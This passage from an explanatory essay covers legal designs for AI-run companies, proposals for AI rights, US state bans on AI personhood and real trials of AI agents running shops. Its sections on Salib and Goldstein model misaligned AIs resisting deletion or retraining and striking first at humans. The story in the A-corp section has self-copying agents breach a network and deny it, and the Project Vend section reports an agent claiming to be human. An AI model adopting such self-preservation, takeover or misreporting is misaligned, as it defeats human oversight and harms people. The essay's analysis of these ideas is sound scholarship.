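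It is also unclear why a firm would apply. Zeberkiewicz describes the liability shield as the incentive, but an ordinary LLC offers one with fewer conditions. Applicants can ask for exemptions from other state rules, though not from criminal or consumer protection law. When Spotlight Delaware asked which rules companies might want waived, Callahan and another committee member couldn't name any.

### Argentina's automated companies

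Argentine law currently requires a company's shareholders to be humans or entities that humans represent, according to El Cronista. On May 29, 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 company law. As The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) explains, the bill would create a "non-human corporation", run by AI agents or robots, that could sign contracts and hold assets. Human shareholders would be optional.

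That goes much further than Delaware. A company with no shareholders would keep its own surplus, as a foundation does, and no human would be the residual claimant. If its rules didn't require it to spend the money on people, it would come close to the arrangement that national accounts can't record.

Milei's government hopes the bill will bring AI ventures to Argentina. It has promised to leave AI unregulated and to keep corporate tax low. It tells investors that a company could operate there without a human board.

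Even the draft's most autonomous format, modeled on a DAO, requires a human legal representative for any act that needs a person's signature. It also requires a human promoter, who sets the company up and has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. Where rules against money laundering apply, the company must also have a human compliance officer. Legal commentators add that directors would still have to answer for any AI system they set up or oversee.

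Most of these people would neither own the company nor run it. The promoter has the most to lose, but a company's obligations at formation may be small, such as legal fees and a first server contract. If the AI manager takes out a large loan three years later, the promoter may have no duty to repay it.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that the bill would remove the accountable human and so open the liability gap that company law exists to prevent. Milei had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company, one of the first companies to sell shares to the public. Harari replied that the company's most consequential act was to burn down the port of Jayakarta in 1619, after which it ruled the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires might become a "new Batavia", after the city the Dutch built on the ruins. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, agreed with Harari and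 wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

Milei answered that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because officials would have a named structure to pursue. He has a point about identification, since a registered company is much easier to sue than a program on an unknown server. But a court can collect only from a company that has money or from somebody who has to pay its debts. Harari's example of the Dutch East India Company doesn't quite fit his argument either, because human directors ran it and human shareholders owned it. Its record is better evidence for limiting what companies may do than for requiring humans to manage them.

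Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the new companies before senators on June 24. Ybarra (2026), in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, quotes him as seeing no reason to think they would be less safe. The bill then stalled. On August 11, Ybarra (2026), in *El oficialismo saca del congelador el proyecto de ley de sociedades*, reported that the governing party had restarted the committee debate despite criticism of the minister's proposals. Specialists disagreed about the bill at an August hearing, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026). The Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General* records testimony from company lawyers and technology entrepreneurs. The bill was still in committee at that stage.

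A text in Congress, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would also allow automated companies and DAOs, but its emphasis is different. Its title includes "human responsibility", and it includes rules for identifying a company's real owners and protecting third parties.

### The A-corp

The Delaware and Argentine bills assume that everyone knows which AI agent is running the company. *How to Count AIs* considers the possibility that nobody knows, and opens with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and brings in models from other developers. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been running through a defense contractor's access points. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the others report that they stayed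 within their instructions.

The article distinguishes two things a court might need to know. One is "thin" identity, which links an AI's action to the human behind it, much as a bank's identity checks link a payment to a customer. In the story, the FBI could use it to learn whose agent chose the illegal route. Registering agents outside company law might also provide this link.

"Thick" identity means identifying the AI actor itself, as a lasting unit with reasonably consistent goals. The article argues for this because penalizing humans won't always work. An owner who doesn't know what an agent is doing can't stop it, however large the fine. A penalty that sets back the agent's own goals might change its behavior, whether or not the agent is conscious. But the penalty has to fall on the right target. If 17 copies share a goal, deleting one may barely hinder the others.

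The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal person that AI systems manage and identifiable humans must own. Each of its official acts must carry a secure digital certificate unique to that A-corp. The owner gives the certificate to a high-level AI manager, which can grant narrower permissions to other AIs.

If an A-corp owned the report seller, its manager could let a research agent spend $50 a day on data, while only the manager could sign a year-long compute contract. A supplier could check the certificate before dealing with either one. A contract made without the certificate would not bind the A-corp, so the supplier wouldn't have to guess what the instruction "get good data" authorized. The certificate would also provide thin identity, because it could be traced to the A-corp and then to its human owner.

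This works better for contracts than for break-ins, because an agent trying to break into a defense contractor's network would have every reason to omit the certificate. The article argues that voluntary adoption would be insufficient, so the law would have to require A-corps.

Thick identity is supposed to emerge without a court having to count the agents. An AI needs money and compute for almost any goal, and the A-corp holds both. A manager that gives broad permissions to an AI with different goals may lose those resources, so it has reason to delegate carefully and check what its subordinates do. A-corps that fail at this waste their money, lose to competitors and eventually can't pay for compute. The surviving companies should be those whose controlling AIs have similar goals. A court can then treat the company as the actor. If the company has to pay $10,000 in damages, the AIs that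 control it have $10,000 less to spend on their goals, and they should take more care next time.

Human ownership weakens this incentive. If the consultant withdraws the $3,000 surplus every month, a fine takes little from the AI manager beyond the money it needs to keep running. If the consultant instead lets the manager spend part of the surplus on its own goals, a fine can take more from it, but the manager is then more of an economic principal and less of a tool.

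Selection also has a limit, because it favors companies that stay solvent and hold together, including those that profit from undetected fraud. The argument therefore depends on courts and regulators catching most of the harm.

### A $200,000 debt and $50,000 to pay it

Suppose the report seller's company has signed contracts for data and compute, and then its customers leave. It owes $200,000 and holds $50,000. Nobody committed fraud, and the business stayed within its stated purpose. The company pays its creditors the $50,000, or 25 cents for each dollar they are owed. The designs differ in who covers the other $150,000.

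| Company | Who may have to cover the $150,000 | When creditors lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Memberless LLC | Nobody | Always |
| Delaware AIC | The member, through the funding duty | If the member can't pay, or a court reads the duty narrowly |
| Argentine company without shareholders | The promoter, for debts from the company's formation; possibly a director who supervised the AI | If the debts arose later and no supervisor is answerable |
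| A-corp | A human owner who could reasonably have prevented the harm | Probably in other cases, if ordinary limited liability applies |

In Delaware, the member could owe more than the shortfall. With a minimum amount of $25,000, the AIC would need assets of more than $225,000 to count as adequately capitalized. It has $50,000, so the member would have to add just over $175,000, of which $150,000 would pay off the creditors.

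That helps only if the member has the money. Since applicants to the sandbox must be entities, the member might be an LLC with $40,000 in its account and limited liability of its own. The creditors would then collect another $40,000 and lose $110,000. An applicant must prove it is adequately capitalized when it applies, but the draft does not require it to stay that way.

In Argentina, how much a data provider recovers could depend on when it signed its contract. One that signed on the company's first day might recover everything from the promoter, while one that signed two years later might recover only its share of the $50,000. The later provider could still try to show that a human director had configured or supervised the AI badly.

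In the A-corp's case, a court would ask whether the owner could reasonably have prevented the loss. An owner who had ignored months of warnings about unpaid bills might be responsible. If customers left for reasons no owner could have foreseen, the creditors would probably bear the $150,000, as they would with any other insolvent company.

The size of the uncovered loss also affects how the company behaves before it fails. Suppose an AI manages a company with $50,000 and no debts, and can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining $100,000 or losing $200,000. The gamble loses $50,000 on average. But the company can lose only its $50,000, so it gains $25,000 on average, and its creditors bear the rest of any loss. Human managers have the same incentive, but the threat of prosecution restrains some of them when a gamble starts to involve fraud. Critics of the Argentine bill object that this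 threat does little to deter an algorithm.

Delaware's funding duty would remove the temptation to gamble if the member is wealthy, because that member would have to cover the whole loss and could retrain or replace the manager. If the member has only $40,000, the member and the company together can lose at most $90,000, and the gamble still gains them $5,000 on average.

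## Should an AI have rights of its own?

In each of those designs, a company owns the money and an AI agent only manages it. A legislature could instead give rights directly to the AI. The report seller would then own its $9,000, owe $50,000 for the data licence in its own name, and be able to sue a customer who refused to pay. No US state has done this, and four have passed laws meant to prevent it.

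### Rights that come separately

*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes legal scholars' two main accounts of legal personhood. On the dominant account, a legal person is anything that holds legal rights or duties, so the law could make almost anything a person. The bundle theory treats personhood as a collection of particular rights and duties, and an entity may have some without the others. For example, a ten-year-old can own a house but can back out of most contracts. A company can also own a house and must keep its contracts, but it can't vote.

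*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares rights for AI with rights over land, which someone may have a right to use but not to sell. It proposes letting societies put together a different bundle of rights for each kind of AI, without first settling whether any AI is conscious.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) is the most developed proposal of this sort. It would give capable AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, which are lawsuits over wrongs such as injury or damage to property.

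| | Own property | Make binding contracts | Sue over harm | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ten-year-old | Yes | Can cancel most of them | Yes, through an adult | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI agent today | No | No, its user is bound | No | No |
| AI under Salib and Goldstein's proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Left open |

They would withhold other rights that humans have. An AI would have no right to improve itself, to copy itself without oversight, or to keep its activities generally private, because each could make it much more powerful before humans noticed.

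### Why each side would strike first

Salib and Goldstein's argument concerns AIs that are misaligned, reason strategically and have roughly human-level abilities, and it doesn't depend on what those AIs deserve. Such an AI might escape human control but could also lose a fight with humans. Salib and Goldstein put current systems in a weaker group, which humans can reliably control.

Under present law, a developer owns its AI and everything the AI earns. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, so the owner has a strong reason to delete or retrain it. Either would keep the AI from achieving its goals, which gives it a reason to resist. Police and courts would help the owner, so the AI also has a reason to act against people other than the owner.

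Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humans and an AI each choose once, either to "attack" the other side or to "ignore" it, meaning leave it alone. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely, and the AI attacks by permanently stopping humans from pursuing their goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
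| AI ignores | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Attacking gives the AI 1,000 instead of 0 if it expects humans to attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it expects them to leave it alone. Attacking is therefore better in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a game in which sensible choices lead to a bad result for everyone.

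The numbers are invented, and the result depends on how they rank. Salib and Goldstein assume that an attacker gains from winning, that fighting destroys resources, and that striking is better than defending. If an unprovoked attack were worth only 2,500, each side would prefer to ignore an opponent who ignored it. They accept that other payoffs would give a different game, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

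Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects deletion. A right not to be deleted might seem to solve the problem. In one example, humans grant this right but still make the AI work for them. The AI gets a payoff of 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. Humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

This arrangement is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 of it to keep the AI obedient. They would have less than 3,000 left and would do better by ignoring the AI, which could then gain by attacking. Humans would also give something up for as long as the right lasted, so an AI would have good reason to doubt that they would keep honoring it.

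### How trade changes the game

Contract rights work differently because a trade can benefit both sides. Suppose an AI offers a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. If both keep the bargain, each gets a payoff of 3. If one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. Without a court, neither would risk the deal, and each would stay at 1. A court can make the cheater pay damages and legal costs. In the model, this cuts the payoff from cheating to 2, so both sides keep their word.

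The other two rights protect the bargain. If the AI had no property rights, its owner could seize the computing time it had earned. If it could not bring tort claims, a buyer could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted worse terms. But a contract not to attack would be useless, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

Each side gains only 3 from a trade, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack ends the game, while the two sides can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001, so if both expect to trade more times than that, neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner.

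Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have had less violence between the two groups in recent times. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade were more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general mechanism, but the groups involved couldn't copy themselves or double their abilities in a year, as AIs might.

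Even in the model, peace isn't guaranteed, because either side should still strike first if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, as soon as AIs can benefit from using them. Humans would then be giving up some of the profit from AIs they could still dominate, which would be a fairly convincing sign that they meant to cooperate.

### Does trade still beat attack?

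The count of 1,667 trades is based on a gain in the distant future being worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that valuing later gains less would generally just raise the number of trades required, but that is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3 ÷ *d*. If *d* is 0.1%, the total is 3,000, so no number of trades can match the 5,000 from an attack. Trade is worth more than an attack only if *d* is below 0.06%. That limit is a discount of about 20% a year with one trade a day, but only about 3% a year with one trade a week.

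The chance that trade will end has the same effect as a discount. An AI that expected humans to repeal its rights in a year would expect 365 daily trades, worth 1,095 in total. These figures are artificial, like the payoffs they come from, but they show that the model requires both a long series of trades and trades that are valuable compared with what a winner could seize.

The AI's expected gain from war could also grow. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. War is then worth 40% to each side, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90%, war is worth 72% to the AI and 8% to humans. Peace is still possible, but it leaves humans with between 8% and 28%. If the AI could win almost certainly and destroy almost nothing, humans would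 have next to nothing to bargain with.

Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would fail against an AI that strong. They argue that it would need extraordinary power, including cheap weapons that gave humans no time to respond or to destroy what the AI wanted. But conflict could start well before then, because humans who expected to lose in five years would have a reason to attack now, and the AI would know it. Salib and Goldstein call this danger a Thucydides Trap and use it to argue against relying on a right not to be deleted. They say that trade avoids the trap by creating new wealth, but that reply is weak if humans expect the AI to take the new wealth too.

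Their other answer is to stop AIs from becoming so strong. An AI with rights would also have duties not to buy weapons or political influence and not to improve its own abilities without human oversight, and it might have to log how it used its computing power. Fines would depend on how much power a violation could bring the AI, even if it had done no harm yet. Humans could also prepare a system to cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. At this stage, safety depends heavily on these controls. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI with no property has nothing to lose by breaking a rule, so fines work only after it has rights.

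They concede that rights could make things worse in one case, where an AI uses its earnings to grow from a dangerous opponent into an unbeatable one. Humans would then be sure to lose a war they might otherwise have won.

### When people have little to sell

Trade also requires people to have something that AIs want. People own computers, land and other resources, but they can sell those only once. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade can last only if human work keeps some value even after AIs are better at every task.

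They rely on comparative advantage, the idea that it can be worth hiring someone who is worse than you at a job. In their example, a lawyer earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour, losing $500 of legal work. An accountant takes an hour and charges $300. Although the lawyer is faster, she hires the accountant. Similarly, an AI that wanted to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its scarce chips for mathematics.

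This works if the AI is short of chips, because people don't need AI chips to live. But if it is short of energy, people compete with it for the same supply. Salib and Goldstein write that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage, since Zhu's ceiling on wages would still apply. As human work becomes less useful, peace also becomes less valuable to the AI. If each trade were worth 0.03 to the AI instead of 3, it would take 166,667 trades to match the payoff from attacking, even if the AI didn't discount future trades.

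The argument is therefore most convincing if humans and AIs stay roughly matched for a long time and each keeps producing things the other values. It offers much less protection if that stage lasts only a few years.

### Would free AIs produce more?

Salib and Goldstein's second argument, which Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* summarizes, is about growth. An AI that can't refuse work, change employers or keep its earnings is unfree labor, like a serf. Unfree labor often made the owners rich but left the rest of society poorer.

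The essay gives several reasons to grant AIs rights of their own. Workers who keep nothing do as little as they can and gain nothing by inventing a better method. Owners also put them where they earn the owner the most profit, which may not be where they are most useful. OpenAI, for instance, would be unlikely to let its best models work as researchers for its competitor Anthropic. And if an AI owns nothing, the law can't make it pay for the harm it does, so the law has to act through an owner who may not control the AI well.

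After Russia abolished serfdom, industrial output rose by between 39% and 86% and total output rose by nearly 18%, according to research by Markevich and Zhuravskaya. Energy workers under East Germany's planned system were less than half as productive as those in West Germany. The essay also credits the roughly 3% of Soviet farmland that stayed in private hands with about half of the country's food.

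The Russian evidence is the most relevant because it concerns a change in the workers' freedom. East German workers earned wages, and they differed from West Germans in equipment and management as well as freedom. Comparing the output per area of Soviet household plots and collective farms exaggerates the effect of private ownership, because households used their plots mostly for vegetables, milk and eggs, while collective farms grew most of the grain and fodder.

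A more serious difficulty is that serfs wanted food, rest and a better life before any landlord gave them orders, whereas a developer shapes an AI's motives in training. If the training succeeds, the AI works hard without pay, and paying it would not make it work harder. If the training fails, the AI may withhold effort, and wages might get more work out of it, but they would also fund goals that nobody meant it to have.

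The essay predicts that training will fail because every leading AI system is misaligned to some degree. But misalignment alone doesn't make wages useful. Paying an AI that sometimes lies about finishing a task would help only if the AI wanted something money could buy.

The essay also argues against the idea that owners could simply force AIs to work well, because AIs are harder to watch and punish than people, and no owner knows enough to put every AI in its best job. This argument addresses threats but not retraining, which lets an owner change what an AI wants, a power no landlord had over a serf.

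The argument about misplaced workers applies partly to AI. A developer may well keep its best model from a rival. But while a serf could work only on the estate he was tied to, a developer can rent copies of the same model to thousands of firms at once, and what those firms will pay shows where the work is most valuable.

Rights would also have to raise growth enough to make up for what the AIs consume. In the essay's example, AIs end up consuming half of all resources, so humans come out ahead only once total output is more than twice what it would have been without those rights. If rights raised growth from 4% to 6% a year, reaching that point would take about 36 years. People would have less in the meantime, unless governments taxed the AIs and shared out the proceeds. Breaking even would take longer if the AIs' share kept growing.

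### Suing an AI like a ship

Leibo and colleagues start from a different problem. Suppose an AI earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. It then harms someone, and the victim can't find a person to sue.

Maritime law has dealt with a similar problem. A ship can do great damage while its owner is in another country or hidden behind shell companies. A court can therefore "arrest" the ship and hear a case against the ship itself. If the owner doesn't come forward and pay, the court can sell the ship to satisfy the claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could likewise seize an AI's operating funds or stop its software. To do this, they would need the AI to be "addressable", meaning that a court could identify it, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. A public register or a cryptographic identity could provide the address.

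Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, dispute the comparison. They point to the 1828 American case *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*. Naming the casks as the defendant let the court decide who should have them and bind every owner to that decision, including any who were unknown or absent. The court didn't hold the wine responsible for anything. Suits against ships work the same way, so suing a ship doesn't make it a person.

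This reading of the law weakens the case for AI personhood more than the practical suggestion. If the consultant died and the report seller then caused harm, a court might be able to award the seller's $9,000 to the victim while still treating the software as property. But somebody would have to obtain the wallet's keys, which could be much harder than chaining a ship to a dock. Personhood would add something only if the AI itself had to act in law, for example by making a contract or defending a claim.

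Leibo and colleagues also discuss rights that protect an entity. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, reflecting the local Māori people's view of it as an ancestor. In a few decades, a family might feel a similar duty to an AI trained on a grandmother's diaries and messages. Alexander and colleagues answer that the legal person in such cases is really an organization of people, who in this case have duties concerning the river.

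### Legal identity

Alexander and colleagues think that the law will eventually have to choose between two kinds of personhood. A company is a "fictional" person, meaning that the law created it and can dissolve it. A human is a person whom the law merely recognizes. This recognition, called legal identity, usually begins with birth registration and brings rights that a government can't normally take away, including life, due process and freedom from slavery.

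Alexander and colleagues tentatively favor legal identity for some future AIs with sufficiently human-like abilities, but would still treat the AI systems of 2025 as objects. They want the law to be consistent, and they don't assume that AIs will have feelings. If people try to marry robot companions, leave them money or set them free, courts will have to fit these cases into rules written for things. Giving AIs a status like a company's would solve some of the problems, but the law could withdraw it at any time, and a company has no legal way to become a natural person. Alexander and colleagues also warn against mixed categories. Slavery laws treated people as persons for some purposes and property for others, which produced extreme contradictions.

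Copying makes the proposal hard to apply. Suppose an AI runs as 1,000 copies. If each copy has a right to life, closing a data center could be a mass killing, but if the right belongs to the model they share, deleting 999 of them might harm nobody. The proposal covers only "suitably individuated" systems, which may rule out any AI that runs as many copies.

Legal identity also conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's plan. They expect humans to override AI rights if AIs attack, and they think this would be easier to justify because the rights exist to keep humans safe. Legal identity is meant to stop humans from withdrawing rights in this way. A government that adopted it for consistency could have no lawful way to shut down a dangerous AI, and more consistent law doesn't seem worth that risk.

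### The case against

Punishing an AI is difficult because it has no body to imprison. Salib and Goldstein would fine it or bar it from certain transactions, as a licensing board does with a dishonest lawyer. But a barred AI might start again as a fresh copy with a new wallet, unless it could be reliably identified as the same AI.

Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, is more concerned about the people behind the AI, and expects AI personhood to shield developers from liability the way companies shield their owners. A victim could sue only the AI, which might own very little. Requiring the AI to carry insurance would help, but nobody knows how much would be enough. Developers shielded from liability would probably take more risks.

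This is a strong objection to copying company law wholesale, but a weaker one to a smaller bundle of rights, because making an AI liable doesn't require releasing anyone else from liability. When an employee injures someone at work, the victim can often sue both the employee and the employer. Legislators could apply the same rule to an AI and its developer. Kalantry notes that California has already taken a step in this direction by barring defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously.

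Responsibility could still shift in practice. If an AI were a separate legal person, a firm could easily blame it when answering to regulators and the public, much as Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot. The sponsor of an Oklahoma bill said he wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI".

Mustafa Suleyman objected that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. That view fits agents such as the report seller, which do a job for somebody and can be switched off. It doesn't address Salib and Goldstein's concern about systems that could resist being switched off, but it does suggest the alternative of not building them. Salib and Goldstein say that a ban might be wise if it were feasible, but that politics and competition between countries stand in the way. They propose rights as a fallback in case developers build these systems anyway.

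### What the state laws cover

Idaho and Utah forbid making an AI a legal person. North Dakota and Tennessee have milder laws that only exclude AI from the statutory definition of "person".

| State | Year | Rule on AI | Is a company managed by AI still a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood" | Probably, if it is an existing type of company |
| North Dakota | 2023 | "Person" excludes AI | Yes, as an organization |
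| Utah | 2024 | Government bodies may not grant or recognize AI personhood | Probably |
| Tennessee | 2026 | "Person" excludes AI, software and machines | Probably |

None of these rules mentions companies managed by AI. Such a company is a legal person separate from the AI, so a ban on AI personhood doesn't obviously affect it. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2022) also protects any "legal or business entity" that the state recognized before July 1, 2022. If that means types of entity rather than individual companies, an LLC formed next year would be protected whoever managed it. A type created later for AI, like Delaware's proposed AIC, would not be protected. A company with no members would be at greater risk, because a court might treat it as AI personhood under another name. The legal scholar Linda Halsey, whom Liebman cites, argues that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts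 with the personhood of companies that operate through AI.

Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars courts, the legislature and any state or local body that makes rules or decides cases from granting an AI legal personhood. It defines personhood to include the rights and obligations of companies as well as those of humans, so an AI cannot be given a company's status either. It is less clear whether Utah could grant an AI a single right, such as owning property, because the definition refers to a person's rights and obligations as a whole. An early draft from the North Dakota Legislative Assembly addressed single rights by barring "any right personhood entails". That draft would also have denied personhood to new corporations, and legislators replaced it.

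The final text of North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1361* counts an organization as a person, and the North Dakota Century Code defines "organization" to include an LLC. The definition of "person" applies unless the context requires otherwise, so a later statute could use the word more broadly.

Tennessee's law took effect as a public chapter in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). The original text of the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 837* (2025) expressly counted corporations as persons. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists the appointment of AI-powered robots as chief executives among the reasons for the bill. Excluding AI from the word "person" could keep an AI out of a post that another law reserves for a person, but a company could still follow the AI's decisions by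 having a human hold the post and approve them.

The sponsors of Idaho's and Utah's bans on AI personhood defended the laws by equating persons with human beings, although both states still treat corporations as persons. Liebman concludes that the laws fit neither main theory of personhood. Kalantry agrees that AI shouldn't be a person but rejects the sponsors' reasoning, and would reconsider if AIs developed interests of their own or if granting them personhood would benefit society.

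Utah's ban also faces a lawsuit. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the ban is vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending when The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* surveyed similar bills in 2026. Oklahoma's House had passed one by 94 votes to 2. Others were pending in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri, and all but Ohio's copied Utah's list of things that can't be persons.

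The Regulatory Review objects that the bills close the question permanently, and proposes that such laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. Any later legislature could repeal an ordinary statute, so the ban would not be permanent. But an expiry date would require the ban's supporters to win another vote to keep it, instead of leaving its opponents to seek a repeal.

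## What happened when AI agents ran businesses

Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights depends on AIs being able to earn money by trading. One way to measure that ability is the test Hadfield and Koh cite, in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months. Mustafa Suleyman called it a "modern Turing test" (Fortune, 2023). He objected that Alan Turing's original test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, doesn't show whether a system can plan.

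In an early attempt at AI business in March 2023, the writer Jackson Fall gave GPT-4 a budget of $100, according to Information Age. The model proposed a marketing website for eco-friendly products, and Fall had to buy the domain name. This fell far short of Suleyman's challenge, which called for an AI to do much more than draft plans and copy. He repeated the challenge in January 2026 and specified that the AI must make the money legally (Agarwal, 2026, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*).

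The test is a poor measure of ordinary competence. Turning $100,000 into $1 million in four months means growing by about 78% a month, which very few human merchants could do. A single success could also be luck. If 1,000 agents each put $100,000 into a gamble with a 1% chance of a tenfold gain, about ten would pass, and the backers of the rest would lose about $99 million. Running an ordinary business at a profit for several months is a more informative test, and a few companies have let AI agents try it.

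### A fridge in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025 the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The trial, Project Vend, lasted about a month, according to The Decoder. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office messaging system. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, filled the fridge and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

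Claudius quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk and refused orders for dangerous items, but the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells for $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When an employee questioned this, it announced an end to discounts but brought them back within days. The largest loss came from metal cubes that Claudius priced below what it had paid. For about a day, it claimed to be a human who would deliver orders in a blue blazer, and Anthropic never established exactly why.

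Andon Labs ran other vending machines too. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in.

The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a business with four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, running on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic hadn't trained either model to run a shop, and it credits much of the improvement to better tools and a simple procedure that made Claudius research a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. The prices and delivery times Claudius quoted went up, but they were more realistic.

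Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, which was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. In one message, Cash set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, reported $2,649.20 so far, and gave the gap as $12,287.25, about $64 too low. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its weaknesses. A separate agent that designed branded clothing and gifts did better, perhaps because it had a distinct job.

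People still did much of the work. They stocked the shelves, rescued the agents from awkward deals and checked every purchase, because Anthropic didn't give Claudius access to a payment page. One employee nearly got Claudius and Cash to agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, but a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

Many of the Anthropic staff who had been testing Claudius for fun had lost interest by then, but reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* gave it a fresh test. Their newsroom machine started with $1,000, and the agents ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. The reporters talked the agent into giving away its stock, and the business went bankrupt. An agent that makes money from people who want a snack can therefore still fail with customers who enjoy tricking it, and a business open to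 the public can't choose its customers.

### A shop and a café on the street

In 2026 Andon Labs opened two businesses to the public. For the first, Andon Market, it signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna a company credit card. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit. SFist (2026) reports that the founders didn't expect the shop to make much money, and that Luna got it ready for opening day in April without scheduling any staff.

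By September, $60,000 remained. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the local news site SFGate, who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found novelty gifts and paperbacks but no other customers. A human clerk stood at the counter, but the reporter had to order an Olipop soda from Luna by telephone, and Luna at first mistook it for a lollipop. Sales were far below the cost of running the AI model. If the shop keeps losing $8,000 a month, the money will run out in spring 2027, about two years before the lease ends. Some of the early spending probably went on opening costs, so the ongoing monthly loss may be lower.

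The other business is a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, had a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. But in about a month the café took in $5,700 and used up more than $16,000 of its budget. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of workers. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, as Willison (2026) notes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. An Andon Labs employee blamed the limit on how much text the model can process at once. When an old order drops out of that text, Mona has no record of placing it.

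Six months later the café was still unprofitable. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the fees for running Mona's model equaled or exceeded the café's revenue. The café mainly lacks customers. If ten customers spend $8 each, the café takes in $80, which wouldn't pay a human manager for a day either, so the fees aren't evidence that an AI manager is too expensive.

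| Trial | Period | Scale | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | About a month in spring 2025 | One office shop | Supplied and stocked it | Loss |
| Project Vend, second phase | Later in 2025 | Four machines | Stocked them, checked purchases, fixed bad deals | Few loss-making weeks by December |
| *Wall Street Journal* newsroom | Late 2025 | $1,000 | Tried to trick the agents | Bankrupt |
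| Andon Market | From April 2026 | $100,000 | Worked in the shop, approved decisions | $60,000 left in September |
| Stockholm café | From April 2026 | $21,000 | Made and served the food | No profit by mid-November |

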